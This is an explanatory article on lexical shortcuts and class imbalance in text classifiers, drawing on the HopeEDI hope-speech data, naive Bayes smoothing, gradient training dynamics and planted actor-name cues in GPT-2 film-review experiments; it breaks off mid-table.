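# Spurious word cues in text classifiers trained on imbalanced data

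## What is a lexical shortcut, and what does class imbalance mean?

Text classification assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, a positive or negative review, or a toxic or civil comment. Most classifiers are built with machine learning. People label example texts by hand, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. Because matching the labels is the only goal of training, a model can learn to react to a word that appears mostly with one label, whatever the reason, and it will often score well that way. The number of examples per label also matters. When one label has ten times as many texts as another and the two share much of their vocabulary, errors tend to occur on texts with the rarer label, and some common ways of scoring a classifier barely reflect those errors.

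### From labelled texts to a predictor

Logistic regression on word counts is simple enough to follow all the way through. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, set out the steps. First, throw away the order of the words and turn each text into a list of counts, one for every word in the vocabulary (a "bag of words"). The model holds one weight per word plus one extra number, the bias. To classify a text it multiplies each count x by the word's weight w, adds everything up and adds the bias b:

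z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts this sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The classifier predicts the positive label if the probability is above 0.5 and the negative label otherwise.

Training sets the weights, which start at zero. For each training text with true label y (1 or 0), the program computes the probability p and changes each word's weight by a small step size times (y − p) times the word's count. Jurafsky and Martin work through one step with two features, the numbers of positive and negative words in a review. Their example is a positive review with three positive words and two negative ones. With a starting probability of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the weight for positive words rises to 0.15, and the weight for negative words also rises, to 0.1.

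The arithmetic is correct. The negative words were in a positive review, and the update raises the weight of every word in the review. Those weights will fall below zero only after further reviews in which negative words mostly come with negative labels. A word's weight depends on the labels it appeared with, given the other words around it, and not on the word's meaning.

Word-count models of this sort were the usual choice until about 2010, after which neural networks gradually replaced them, according to the survey *The Text Classification Pipeline* (Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia, 2024). The most relevant neural model here is BERT, which *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes in detail. BERT has about 100 million adjustable numbers and is pretrained on about 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and books before it is given any labelled examples. During pretraining,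 the program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), blanks out most of those, and adjusts the network to fill the gaps using the words on both sides. The trained network represents each token as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. "Masterpiece" therefore gets a different representation on its own than it does after "hardly a", which isn't possible with a bag of words.

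The next step, fine-tuning, adds a small classifier on top of the pretrained network and continues training on labelled examples of one task. The network can now use much richer information than word counts. But fine-tuning has the same goal as logistic regression, to make the correct training labels probable, so it does not penalize the network for relying on a word that happens to predict the label in the training data.

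### "Masterpiece", "Spielberg" and "this"

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a word-count logistic regression to film reviews and looked at the words with large weights. The positive words included "Spielberg" and "animated" as well as the expected "masterpiece" and "enjoyable". The negative words included "boring" and "failure", but also "Seagal" (from Steven Seagal, an actor known for martial-arts films), which was weighted more heavily than "failure".

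The weight on "Spielberg" comes from the good reviews that many of Steven Spielberg's films have had. The name is a *word cue*, a word whose presence changes how likely each label is in the training data. "Masterpiece" is also a word cue. Label counts can't tell the two apart, so that takes a judgement about meaning. Wang and Culotta call the link between a word and a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in choosing the label, and spurious otherwise.

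One way to think about a lexical shortcut is to swap the word and see whether the label changes. Their data contain two positive sentences, one with the phrase "under the direction of Spielberg" and one with "under the direction of Kevin", so changing the name doesn't change the label. Another positive sentence starts "it's refreshing to see a movie that", but a close match with "rare" in place of "refreshing" is negative.

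Spurious cues are common. Among the heavily weighted words that annotators labelled in the film data, they judged 90 spurious and 174 genuine. For reviews of Kindle books, they judged 119 spurious and 100 genuine. The annotators agreed most of the time (96% in the example Wang and Culotta give), so people seem to understand the distinction similarly. Some researchers dispute the distinction and hold that every single-word cue is spurious, because context can override any of them.

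People use a word like "this" in both praise and complaint. If it occurs at the same rate in both classes, it carries no evidence about the label and isn't a cue. But a word with no bearing on the label can still occur at different rates. If happy reviewers happened to write "this" more often than unhappy ones, it would be a spurious word cue in those data.

A *lexical shortcut* is a word cue that a trained model uses even though the word does not determine the label and may fail as a cue on other data. A cue in the data, such as "Spielberg", becomes a shortcut only if a model uses it, and in principle a model might not.

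Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "Spielberg" a weight of +1.2 and "boring" a weight of −1.0, with every other word and the bias at zero. For the review "Spielberg's new film is boring", the weights sum to z = 0.2, which gives a 0.55 probability that the review is positive, so the model wrongly labels it positive. If the review named an unknown director instead, z would fall to −1.0 and the probability to 0.27, and the model would correctly label it negative.

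Ordinary testing tends to miss this because the test set is usually a random slice of the same collection as the training set. "Spielberg" goes with good reviews there as well, so the shortcut improves the test score. It can cause errors when the data change. Wang and Culotta give the example of a bad new Spielberg film, whose reviews the model may mark as positive. They also give a more harmful example, in which the names of ethnic groups correlate with the "toxic" label in online comments because those groups are often the targets of harassment. A classifier that has learned this cue may flag harmless comments that mention them.

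### Imbalance, and the hope speech data

The film reviews had equal numbers of positive and negative texts, but real collections seldom do. *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* (Henning, Beluch and colleagues, 2022) defines class imbalance as a setting in which one or more classes are considerably less frequent than others. With two labels, the *majority class* is the one with more training examples and the *minority class* is the one with fewer. The *imbalance ratio* is the size of the majority class divided by the size of the minority class. The ratio at which imbalance becomes a concern depends on the task. Henning and colleagues also note that the problem gets worse when the classes overlap in their features, which are words in a word-count model.

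HopeEDI, a collection of YouTube comments, has both properties. Chakravarthi (2020) built it to help find encouraging comments, whereas many systems look for abuse. Hope speech here means comments that "offer support, reassurance, suggestions, inspiration and insight". The English comments come from videos on subjects such as women in science, LGBTIQ issues, COVID-19 and Black Lives Matter. At least three people labelled each batch, and each comment received the majority label. Their agreement was a middling 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some comments were hard to label. For example, some annotators considered "God gave us a choice" hopeful and others did not.

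"Non-hope" is a catch-all label. It includes slurs and attacks, but also comments that are neither hopeful nor hateful, such as "How is that the same thing???" A catch-all label is usually the largest class, and here the training set has 20,778 non-hope texts and 1,962 hope texts, an imbalance ratio of 10.6. (Another 22 comments had a third label for other languages, and later work on the English data dropped them.) The *base rate* of hope, its share of all the training texts, is 8.6%.

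The minority class in HopeEDI has nearly two thousand examples, so it is small mainly in comparison with the larger class. Henning and colleagues cite experiments on recognising names in text, with artificially imbalanced data, in which a model needed about 25 examples of a class to predict it at all and about 100 to predict it with some accuracy. Those thresholds don't carry over directly to HopeEDI because the tasks differ.

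*Overlapping Word Removal is All You Need* (Lekshmi Ammal, Ravikiran and colleagues, 2022) reports 7,292 distinct words in the hope training texts and 33,458 in the non-hope texts. *Shared words*, which the study later deleted from the comments, are those that occur in both. There are 5,084 of them, making up 70% of the hope vocabulary but only 15% of the non-hope vocabulary. The rest are *class-exclusive words*, with 2,208 in the hope texts and 28,374 in the non-hope texts. The paper's introduction gives 33,458 as the size of the whole training vocabulary, but its table lists that figure as the non-hope count alone, which makes the total 35,666.

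The exact figures are not fully reliable. Chakravarthi counted 29,383 distinct words in the entire English collection, including the test texts, which is fewer than the other count gives for one class of the training set. The counts probably differ because the text was split into words in different ways. The vocabulary grows quickly if, for example, "love" and "love!" are treated as two words.

A word that occurs in both classes can still be strong evidence for one of them if it occurs at a much higher rate there. The *likelihood ratio* measures this evidence as the word's rate in minority texts divided by its rate in majority texts, and a ratio of 1 means no evidence either way. For example, a word that occurs in 100 hope texts and 100 non-hope texts is in 5.1% of hope texts but only 0.5% of non-hope texts, so its likelihood ratio is 10.6. It would have to occur in about 1,059 non-hope texts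 to carry no evidence.

Lekshmi Ammal and colleagues found that a fine-tuned multilingual BERT classed the comment "This world needs love" as non-hope with probability 0.53. A tool that estimates each word's contribution gave "this" the largest value of the four, 0.08, ahead of "love" at 0.05. They take the result as a sign that the model reacts to a word with no relevant meaning. They may well be right, but they don't report how often "this" occurs in each class, so it is unclear whether the word is a cue in these data or the estimate is mostly noise.

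### Scoring a classifier when one class is rare

*Accuracy* is the share of all texts that the classifier labels correctly. The HopeEDI test set has 2,843 comments, excluding those in other languages, and 250 of them are labeled "hope". A classifier that labels every comment "non-hope" gets 2,593 right, an accuracy of 0.91. Jurafsky and Martin give a more extreme example, in which a company wants to find the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. Labeling every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100.

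Better measures look at one class at a time. For the hope class, *precision* is the share of comments labelled hope that really are hope, and *recall* is the share of real hope comments that the classifier finds:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

A false positive here is a non-hope comment that the classifier labels hope, and a false negative is a hope comment that it misses. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower of the two. With a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, F1 is 0.18, while a plain average would be 0.55.

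Each class has its own F1, and the two common ways to combine them are *macro F1*, a plain average that counts every class equally, and *weighted F1*, which counts each class in proportion to its size. For the classifier that always answers "non-hope", recall on non-hope is 1.0 and precision is 0.912, so F1 on that class is 0.954. F1 on hope is zero. Macro F1 is therefore (0.954 + 0) / 2 = 0.48, while weighted F1 is 0.912 × 0.954 + 0.088 × 0 = 0.87. A reader who sees only the weighted F1 might think the classifier is decent.

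Chakravarthi trained several standard classifiers on word statistics from HopeEDI, and one of them, a support vector machine, did exactly this on the test set.

| Classifier | Recall on hope | F1 on hope | F1 on non-hope | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "non-hope" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Support vector machine | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
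| Decision tree | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

The macro column averages the hope and non-hope scores. Chakravarthi's own macro figures are lower (0.32 for the support vector machine) because they also include the other-language label, which had three test comments and a score of zero.

The support vector machine finds none of the hope comments and logistic regression finds 59% of them, yet their weighted F1 is the same to two decimals. Logistic regression also produces many false alarms (its precision on hope is only 0.33), and because weighted F1 gives the large class more weight, these cancel the gain. Logistic regression is still clearly the better choice for finding hope speech. Weighted F1 is therefore close to useless on its own for this kind of task, and Lekshmi Ammal and colleagues are right to complain that earlier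 work on hope speech relied on it.

### Accuracy group by group

Macro F1 brings out a neglected class. It can still miss a lexical shortcut, because the texts on which a cue misleads may be a small part of either class. The remedy is to split the test set by label and by cue at once. Each combination is a *group*, and *worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, with the number that some model gets right in each group:

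| | Contains "Spielberg" | Does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 44 of 45 (98%) | 410 of 455 (90%) |
| Negative review | 1 of 5 (20%) | 446 of 495 (90%) |

Overall accuracy is 90.1%, and worst-group accuracy is 20%. Suppose the weight of "Spielberg" is set to zero, and the model then gets 40 of the 45 positive Spielberg reviews right and 4 of the 5 negative ones. Overall accuracy falls to 90.0%, but worst-group accuracy rises to 80%. Wang and Culotta similarly point out that, on real data, removing spurious words need not improve accuracy on a random sample, because those words were helping on most of the texts that contain them.

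They divide their test sentences into a "majority group", where the cue helps, and a "minority group", where it misleads. These names are easy to confuse with the majority and minority class. In the table above, the negative Spielberg reviews are a minority group even though the classes are equal in size.

On imbalanced data, a low worst-group accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier relies on a particular word. The classifier that always predicts "non-hope" ignores the words in a comment, yet its worst-group accuracy is zero whichever word is used to define the groups. Comparing groups with the same label helps to distinguish reliance on a word from the effect of class imbalance. Among negative reviews in the table, accuracy is 20% with "Spielberg" and 90% without it, which suggests that the word causes the errors. For the always-"non-hope" classifier, accuracy on hope comments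 is zero with or without the chosen word, so the word isn't the cause. This comparison is difficult in practice because the groups can be very small. HopeEDI has only 250 hope comments to test on, so a word that occurs in 4% of them gives a group of ten, in which a single comment changes the accuracy by ten percentage points.

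## Why do shared words push predictions toward the majority class?

When a comment contains only words that both classes use equally often, a classifier can only label it by the base rate. In HopeEDI, 91.4% of the training comments are non-hope, so the classifier predicts non-hope. Much of the apparent push toward the majority class is just this default. But some training methods add a real push, so that even a word that carries no evidence can count against the smaller class.

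### The odds, word by word

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a text is hope speech, given that it contains a word w:

P(hope | w) = P(w | hope) × P(hope) / P(w)

P(w | hope) is the share of hope texts that contain w, and P(hope) is the base rate. The formula for non-hope has the same P(w) underneath, so dividing one by the other cancels it:

P(hope | w) / P(non-hope | w) = [P(hope) / P(non-hope)] × [P(w | hope) / P(w | non-hope)]

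The odds of a class after reading a word are the class's base-rate odds times the word's likelihood ratio. In HopeEDI, the base-rate odds of the hope class are 1,962 / 20,778 = 0.094, or 1 to 10.6.

A word that occurs in 20% of the texts in each class appears in about 392 hope texts and 4,156 non-hope texts. Of these 4,548 texts, 8.6% are hope texts, the same as the base rate.

With several words, the classifier needs the probability of the whole combination in each class. According to course slides from Stanford University, estimating every combination directly would take an enormous number of training examples. *Naive Bayes* classifiers avoid this by assuming that words occur independently within a class, which lets them multiply the words' likelihood ratios.

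| Words in the text | Chance of hope in HopeEDI | Chance of hope if the classes were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Only words with ratio 1 | 8.6% | 50% |
| One word with ratio 3 | 22% | 75% |
| Two words with ratio 3 | 46% | 90% |
| Three words with ratio 3 | 72% | 96% |
| One word with ratio 10.6 | 50% | 91% |

When the classes are equal in size, one word that is three times as common in hope texts as in other texts is enough for a hope label, but in HopeEDI even two such words aren't enough.

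Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The base rate contributes −2.36 and each word with a ratio of 3 adds 1.10, so the result has the same form as the sum z in logistic regression, with −2.36 in place of the bias b. Rennie, Shih and colleagues (2003) note in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* that naive Bayes, logistic regression and linear support vector machines all have linear decision boundaries but differ in the method used to set the weights and bias.

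The independence assumption is often badly wrong. If two words of ratio 3 always occur together, the second adds no information, and the true chance of hope is 22%, not the 46% that assuming independence gives. Rennie and colleagues give the example of classifying documents as being about Boston or San Francisco. Naive Bayes counts "San" and "Francisco" separately, so it labels a document that mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times as being about San Francisco.

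This error can favour the minority class. In a collection of Reuters news stories, articles about barley were so rare (about 1 in 229) that the counts gave a base-rate term of −5.43. In the most extreme setting Rennie and colleagues found, the term had to be −94.6 for the classifier to reach its lowest error rate. Their likely explanation is that double counting had strongly biased the classifier toward barley.

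### Shared at equal rates, or only shared

A word that appears in both classes can still help tell them apart, though writing on this subject often treats the sharing itself as the problem. A word found in 30% of hope texts and 10% of non-hope texts has a likelihood ratio of 3, which makes it a fairly useful cue for hope. A word with the rates reversed has a ratio of 1/3 and cuts the chance of hope from 8.6% to 3%. If a comment contains one word of each kind, their effects cancel out.

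The 5,084 shared words in HopeEDI could include cues for hope, cues for non-hope and words that are evidence for neither, and these can't be identified from the count alone. Lekshmi Ammal and colleagues suggest that the frequency of duplicated words biases the network's representations, but their explanation doesn't distinguish between the three kinds either.

Words that appear at equal rates in both classes hurt the minority class because they leave its texts short of evidence. A hope comment needs a combined ratio above 10.6 to get the right label, while a non-hope comment needs no evidence from its words. Chakravarthi reports an average of about 18 words per comment, so a hope comment has few chances to include strong cues.

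### When the base rate is the right guide

*Naive bayes document classification* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the University of Windsor, says to choose the class with the highest base rate when the words give no clear evidence. This choice makes the fewest errors. For the 4,548 texts that contain the word from the 20% example, labeling them all "non-hope" produces 392 errors, while labeling them all "hope" produces 4,156. A classifier can therefore miss a large share of the hope comments without having learned anything false about words.

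The rule stops being right if the base rate changes. If a classifier trained on HopeEDI is run on a support forum where half the comments are hopeful, two independent words with a ratio of 3 each mean a 90% chance of hope, but the classifier still computes 46% and answers "non-hope". If word rates within each class are the same on the forum as in HopeEDI, replacing the old base-rate odds of 0.094 with the new odds of 1 corrects the error without changing any word's ratio.

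Choosing the more probable class is also the wrong rule when one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing a hope comment is c times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier minimizes expected harm by answering "hope" whenever the odds of hope exceed 1/c. With c = 10.6, the cut-off falls to a probability of 8.6%, and a single word with a ratio slightly above 1 is enough for a text to pass it. Class weights and focal loss, two common changes to the training objective, are meant to make the model weight errors unequally in a similar way. Macro F1 also weights errors unequally, so a classifier that is as accurate as possible can score very poorly on it without any contradiction between the two scores.

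### Word rates estimated from few examples

The explanation so far assumes that the classifier uses the true rate of each word. In practice, it estimates the rates from training texts, and the estimates are noisier for the class with fewer texts. Rennie and colleagues found that this produces a separate bias, which they call skewed data bias. They treat the classes as equally likely in advance, so the base rate does not contribute to this bias.

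A coin example illustrates this. Class 1 is a coin that lands heads 25% of the time, and class 2 is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A classifier is trained on one flip from class 1 and two from class 2. It uses the share of heads in each sample as its estimate, then predicts which coin produced a new head. The right answer is class 1, because that coin lands heads more often. But 75% of the time the single flip from class 1 is a tail, which makes the estimated rate of heads for class 1 zero. Over all possible training samples, the classifier picks class 2 with probability 0.27 and class 1 with probability 0.24, and the rest are ties.

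When the new flip is tails, the common outcome, the bias reverses and the classifier more often picks class 1, the coin with less data. In text, almost any particular word is a rare outcome, like heads, and a small class will often have no example of it, so the bias is toward the larger class.

Rennie and colleagues also give a more general argument. Naive Bayes adds up logarithms of estimated rates, and underestimating a rate lowers its logarithm by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. Noise therefore lowers the average weight, and it does so more for the class with less data, because its estimates are noisier. The effect is larger for rarer words. If a word should occur 10 times in the hope texts and 106 times in the non-hope texts, the loss is roughly 5% for hope and 0.5% for non-hope, which hardly matters. For words that should occur once or twice, the loss can be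 large.

### What smoothing does to the small class

An estimated rate of zero would be a disaster, because a single unseen word would multiply the odds by zero. The usual cure is *smoothing*, which pretends that every word in the vocabulary occurred one extra time in each class:

estimated rate = (occurrences of the word in the class + 1) / (all word occurrences in the class + vocabulary size)

Chakravarthi counted 522,717 words, 29,383 of them distinct, in 28,451 English comments. If hope and non-hope comments are equally long, the training set has about 36,000 words of hope text and 382,000 of non-hope text. Smoothing adds 29,383 imaginary words to each total, which nearly doubles the hope total to about 65,400 but increases the non-hope total by only 8%, to about 411,400.

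| Occurrences in hope texts | Occurrences in non-hope texts | Ratio from the raw counts | Ratio after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 3,820 | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 106 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 6.3 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 12.6 |

The top row shows a common word that both classes use at the same rate. The word carries no evidence about the class, but after smoothing, each occurrence multiplies the odds of hope by 0.59. Ten such words in a comment multiply the odds by about 0.005. These shared words push predictions toward the majority class entirely because of the estimation method. Smoothing also weakens genuine hope cues, as the row with 30 occurrences shows.

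Rare words push predictions toward the minority class instead. A word that occurs once in the non-hope texts and never in the hope texts counts as evidence for hope, with a ratio of 3.1. It would have to occur six times in the non-hope texts, and still never in the hope texts, to count as evidence for non-hope. But most words in an ordinary comment are common, so the prediction for the whole comment usually shifts toward the majority class.

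This may partly explain why Chakravarthi's naive Bayes classifier found almost none of the hope comments (its recall was 0.00 to two decimals). The classifier added 0.7 imaginary occurrences per word instead of 1, so by the same arithmetic, a common word that carries no evidence would have a ratio of 0.67. That figure is rough because the classifier used reweighted word counts, and the low base rate of hope comments probably caused much of the failure anyway. Logistic regression did much better with the same features, so they did contain usable evidence. But it labelled about 450 comments "hope" when only 250 were, which suggests a setting that favoured the rare class.

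Rennie and colleagues found that the weights were unstable when they tracked 18 strongly predictive words in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. As the training set grew from 10 to 1,000 examples per class, the weights rose and changed order. The word with the smallest weight at up to 100 examples per class had the eleventh largest at 1,000.

Rennie and colleagues' remedy, complement naive Bayes, estimates the weights for each class from the texts of all the *other* classes, so every estimate rests on a more even amount of data. Together with a correction for double counting, it raised accuracy from 58% to 89% on the Industry Sector collection, whose classes differ in size, but only from 84.8% to 85.7% on 20 Newsgroups, whose classes are equal. These results are weaker evidence for skewed data bias than they appear, because Rennie and colleagues also report that ordinary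 naive Bayes reached about 85% on Industry Sector once they tuned the amount of smoothing. Most of the gap seems to have come from the untuned smoothing, which added a full imaginary occurrence of every word.

The complement method alone changes nothing in a two-class problem like HopeEDI. The complement of hope is non-hope, so the classifier still compares the same two sets of rates.

Frank and Bouckaert (2006), in *Naive Bayes for text classification with unbalanced classes*, propose a correction that adjusts the imaginary counts. They report a significant gain in the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random text from a class above a random text from outside it. Changing the base-rate term adds the same number to every text's score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the gain must come from the word weights.

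### The first steps of gradient training

Logistic regression and neural networks start from initial weights and improve them step by step, rather than counting words and smoothing the counts. The majority class dominates the early steps.

Logistic regression changes a word's weight in proportion to (y − p) times the word's count. With hope as the positive label and all weights at zero, the predicted probability p is 0.5 for every text. Each hope text that contains the word once therefore adds 0.5 to the update, and each such non-hope text subtracts 0.5. For the word in 20% of both classes, the 392 hope texts that contain it add 196, and the 4,156 non-hope texts that contain it subtract 2,078. The first step therefore gives the word a negative weight, even though it is equally common in both classes and is not evidence for either.

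Even a word that is a real cue for hope can be pushed toward non-hope. A word that appears in 30% of hope texts and 10% of non-hope texts gets a pull of 294 toward hope and 1,039 toward non-hope. At this first step, only words with a likelihood ratio above 10.6 move toward hope.

This effect is temporary because the bias b soon comes to represent the base rate. It gets a downward pull of 9,408 units, more than any word that occurs at most once per text. Once b has lowered p to 0.086 for a typical text, a hope text pulls upward by 0.914 and a non-hope text pulls downward by only 0.086. The pulls on the 20% word then cancel, and the word of ratio 3 gets a net upward pull of 359. The early errors disappear if training runs long enough, but a model that stops training too soon keeps some of them.

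Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, studied the same problem in neural networks. With 60 majority examples for every minority example, recall on the majority class rose to 1 within the first pass over the data, and recall on the minority class fell to 0. They call this the minority initial drop. The test set was balanced, so the base rate did not justify favoring the majority class. After about 200 passes, the network was still not learning the minority class. By then, a variant that scales each class's gradient (the update computed from its examples) to the same length had beaten the best result that ordinary training reached in 3,500 passes.

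Their analysis gives the condition under which a small step improves both classes at once. Let C be the length of the majority gradient divided by the length of the minority gradient, and let α be the angle between them. The step reduces the minority's error only if

1 + C × cos(α) > 0

If the two classes' gradients are equally long, a training step lowers the loss on both classes unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If the majority class's gradient is 10.6 times as long (C = 10.6), the step lowers the minority class's loss only when the angle between the gradients is below about 95 degrees. At larger angles, the step lowers the majority class's loss but raises the minority's.

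Most neural networks train on small random batches, which can contain few or no minority-class examples. Lekshmi Ammal and colleagues used batches of eight comments. If the batches are random draws from HopeEDI, 49% contain no hope comment, and most of the rest contain only one, which gives a poor estimate of the gradient for the whole hope class. Francazi and colleagues found that making the gradients equally long was not enough to prevent the drop when batches were small. The drop disappeared when every batch held equal numbers from each class.

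They also found that the influence of imbalance fades over training. The effect depends on the ratio C, which roughly follows the imbalance ratio only at the start of training. A class that is harder to learn could have the same effect even if it were not small.

This effect can take a long time to fade. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) compared a model that fits only the majority group with one that fits all the data. The groups can be any split of the data, not only a split by label. They proved that if the minority's part of the training error is small and smooth enough, every solution for the majority alone lies within 4τ/δ of a solution for the full data. τ limits the slope and curvature of the minority's part of the error, and δ is the least curvature of the majority's part near its solutions.

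Training moves slowly away from the majority-only solution because the gradients near it are tiny, even when the solution for the full data is close by. In an experiment on small photographs, with a minority of about 3%, the two solutions differed by only 0.6% of the overall size of the weights, but getting from one to the other took 469 passes over the data. Bachoc and colleagues report that the effect persists with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm.

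Their experiments used images and tabular data. Fine-tuning a language model takes far fewer passes over the data (Lekshmi Ammal and colleagues used ten), but it starts from a network that already represents text well. It is unclear how well the training times from the image and tabular experiments apply to fine-tuning.

### Accidental cues in a scarce class

A small class can also lead a classifier to accept false evidence *for* that class. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a feature that is unrelated to the label and present in half of all examples. With n minority examples, the chance that all of them have the feature or all of them lack it is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1−n). This chance falls from certainty with one example to 1 in 512 with ten. A dataset with 10,000 such features and ten minority examples would therefore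 have about 20 features on which all ten agree by accident.

Extra majority examples help expose these accidents. About half of them will have the feature too, so its likelihood ratio is only about 2, and this becomes clearer as majority examples are added. More imbalance can therefore make a classifier *less* dependent on false cues. The extra examples don't help if the feature hardly ever occurs in the majority class, as with the copyright tags on images that Hackstein and Bender mention.

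Few words appear in half of all texts, so accidental cues look different in text. A word that people use in 0.1% of comments, regardless of label, should appear in about 21 non-hope comments and two hope comments in the HopeEDI training set, but there is a 14% chance that it appears in no hope comments. It would then seem exclusive to non-hope comments, which would also push predictions toward the majority class. But a word that occurs only once in the training set has an 8.6% chance of being in a hope comment. If it is, its ratio in the smoothing example above is 12.6, which is enough to get an otherwise neutral comment classified as "hope".

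Hackstein and Bender tested their argument on images, not text. One experiment used microscope images of tissue from different hospitals. They made the hospital a misleading cue by having one hospital supply 90% of the minority class and 10% of the majority class. They then kept the minority class at 100 images and added majority images. Average accuracy over the four combinations of label and hospital was lowest with equal classes, rose at moderate imbalance, and dropped at 30 to 1. This fits the idea that extra majority examples help up to a point.

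Their main experiments removed the hospital cue and added two tasks on photographs of faces, recognising a smile and recognising whether the person is male. These are the F1 scores, in percent, with ordinary training:

| Minority examples | Imbalance ratio | Smile | Male | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 77.2 | 82.3 | 86.9 |
| 100 | 30 | 74.9 | 78.3 | 85.3 |
| 200 | 10 | 84.5 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
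| 200 | 30 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 90.2 |

Doubling the minority class raised scores by 4 to 8 points, while tripling the imbalance ratio lowered them by 1 to 4, so in these data the number of minority examples mattered more than the ratio. When Hackstein and Bender put equal numbers of each class in every batch, raising the ratio from 10 to 30 improved the scores on both face tasks but lowered them slightly on tissue, so extra majority examples can help, but not reliably.

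They also tried to remove the false cues by altering images just enough to flip the classifier's prediction, having a second model label the altered images, and continuing to train the classifier on them. With 100 minority examples and a ratio of 10, the score on smiles rose to 89.6. This is weaker support for their theory than it seems, because the second model had been trained on ample data and supplied labels for 1,000 extra images. That much new information would probably help even if false cues were not the main problem.

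HopeEDI has 1,962 minority examples, so a binary feature assigned at random has no realistic chance of matching them all. The risk of a spurious match in HopeEDI is limited to rare words. The risk is much greater in a dataset whose smallest class has a few dozen examples.

### Overlap and imbalance together

Heap, Bain and colleagues (2017), in *Word Vector Enrichment of Low Frequency Words in the Bag-of-Words Model*, list small classes, rare words and overlapping vocabulary among the difficulties of classifying short texts by word counts. In their data on armed conflicts, reports labelled "condemning an attack" shared much of their vocabulary with reports labelled "military attack". The paper doesn't measure how much each difficulty contributes to the problem.

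Denil and Trappenberg (2011), in *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance*, studied these effects using artificial points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. They controlled the share of points in the majority class and the degree of overlap, from 0 (the classes occupy separate regions) to 1 (both spread evenly over the whole square). They trained support vector machines on 25 to 6,400 points and measured F1 on the minority class.

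Denil and Trappenberg measured the effects of class imbalance and class overlap separately, then tested whether the two effects add up when combined. Imbalance alone did almost no harm when there was enough training data, even with 95% of the points in one class. Overlap alone lowered F1 steadily, by about as much as it would for the best possible classifier. With large training sets, the two together lowered scores much more than the sum of their separate effects. Scores fell suddenly at an overlap of about 0.6 with 78% of the points in the majority class, and beyond that point more training data made no difference.

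Denil and Trappenberg blame a hidden form of overfitting, in which the classifier draws needlessly complicated boundaries where the classes are mixed. That may be part of the cause, but the odds formula already implies an interaction between overlap and imbalance. Where the classes overlap completely, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the prediction depends only on the base rate. If the classes are equal in size, random guessing still finds about half the points in each. With a 78% majority, however much data there is, the most accurate choice is always the majority class, which finds none of the minority points.

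HopeEDI is well past 78%, but its degree of overlap on this scale is unknown. Denil and Trappenberg's measure depends on how similar the two classes' distributions are. A count of shared words doesn't show this, because two classes could share every word in the vocabulary and still be easy to tell apart.

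## Do pretrained and large language models rely on word cues too?

Pretrained and large language models also rely on word cues, though the extent varies widely. Models from BERT to Llama 3 change their answers when a researcher swaps a word that is irrelevant to the label. The clearest evidence comes from experiments with planted cues. The researcher inserts a word into training texts of one class, which sets the strength of the cue, then inserts it into test texts of the other class and counts the extra errors.

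### Actors' names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews. Each experiment used two actors, such as Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage. They put the "Good" actor's name only into positive training reviews and the "Bad" actor's name only into negative ones. A program found the actors already named in each review, so that a new name could replace an old one and the sentence would still read naturally. The researchers cut every review to two sentences and fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model that predicts the next word, to answer "A" for negative or "B" for positive. Both the training and test data had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

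In the main run, each name appeared in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 72 of them. The test used about 10,000 reviews in three versions each. These are the average accuracies of four models, each trained with a different pair of actors:

| | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative review | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

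A conflicting name lowers performance by 33 percentage points on average. Only the name changes, so neither the base rate nor the difficulty of the reviews can explain the drop.

GPT-2's behavior here is reasonable given its training data. A name that occurs in 72 positive reviews and no negative ones is strong evidence that a review is positive. Even after smoothing adds one imaginary review per class, the odds are 73 to 1. Two sentences of a review are often weaker evidence, since accuracy with the original names is only 77%.

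The effect depends heavily on how often the name occurs. Averaging the results of the four models on negative reviews gives these figures:

| Training reviews with each name | Accuracy with original actor | Accuracy with Good actor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 75.5% | 74.8% |
| 0.03% | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| 0.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
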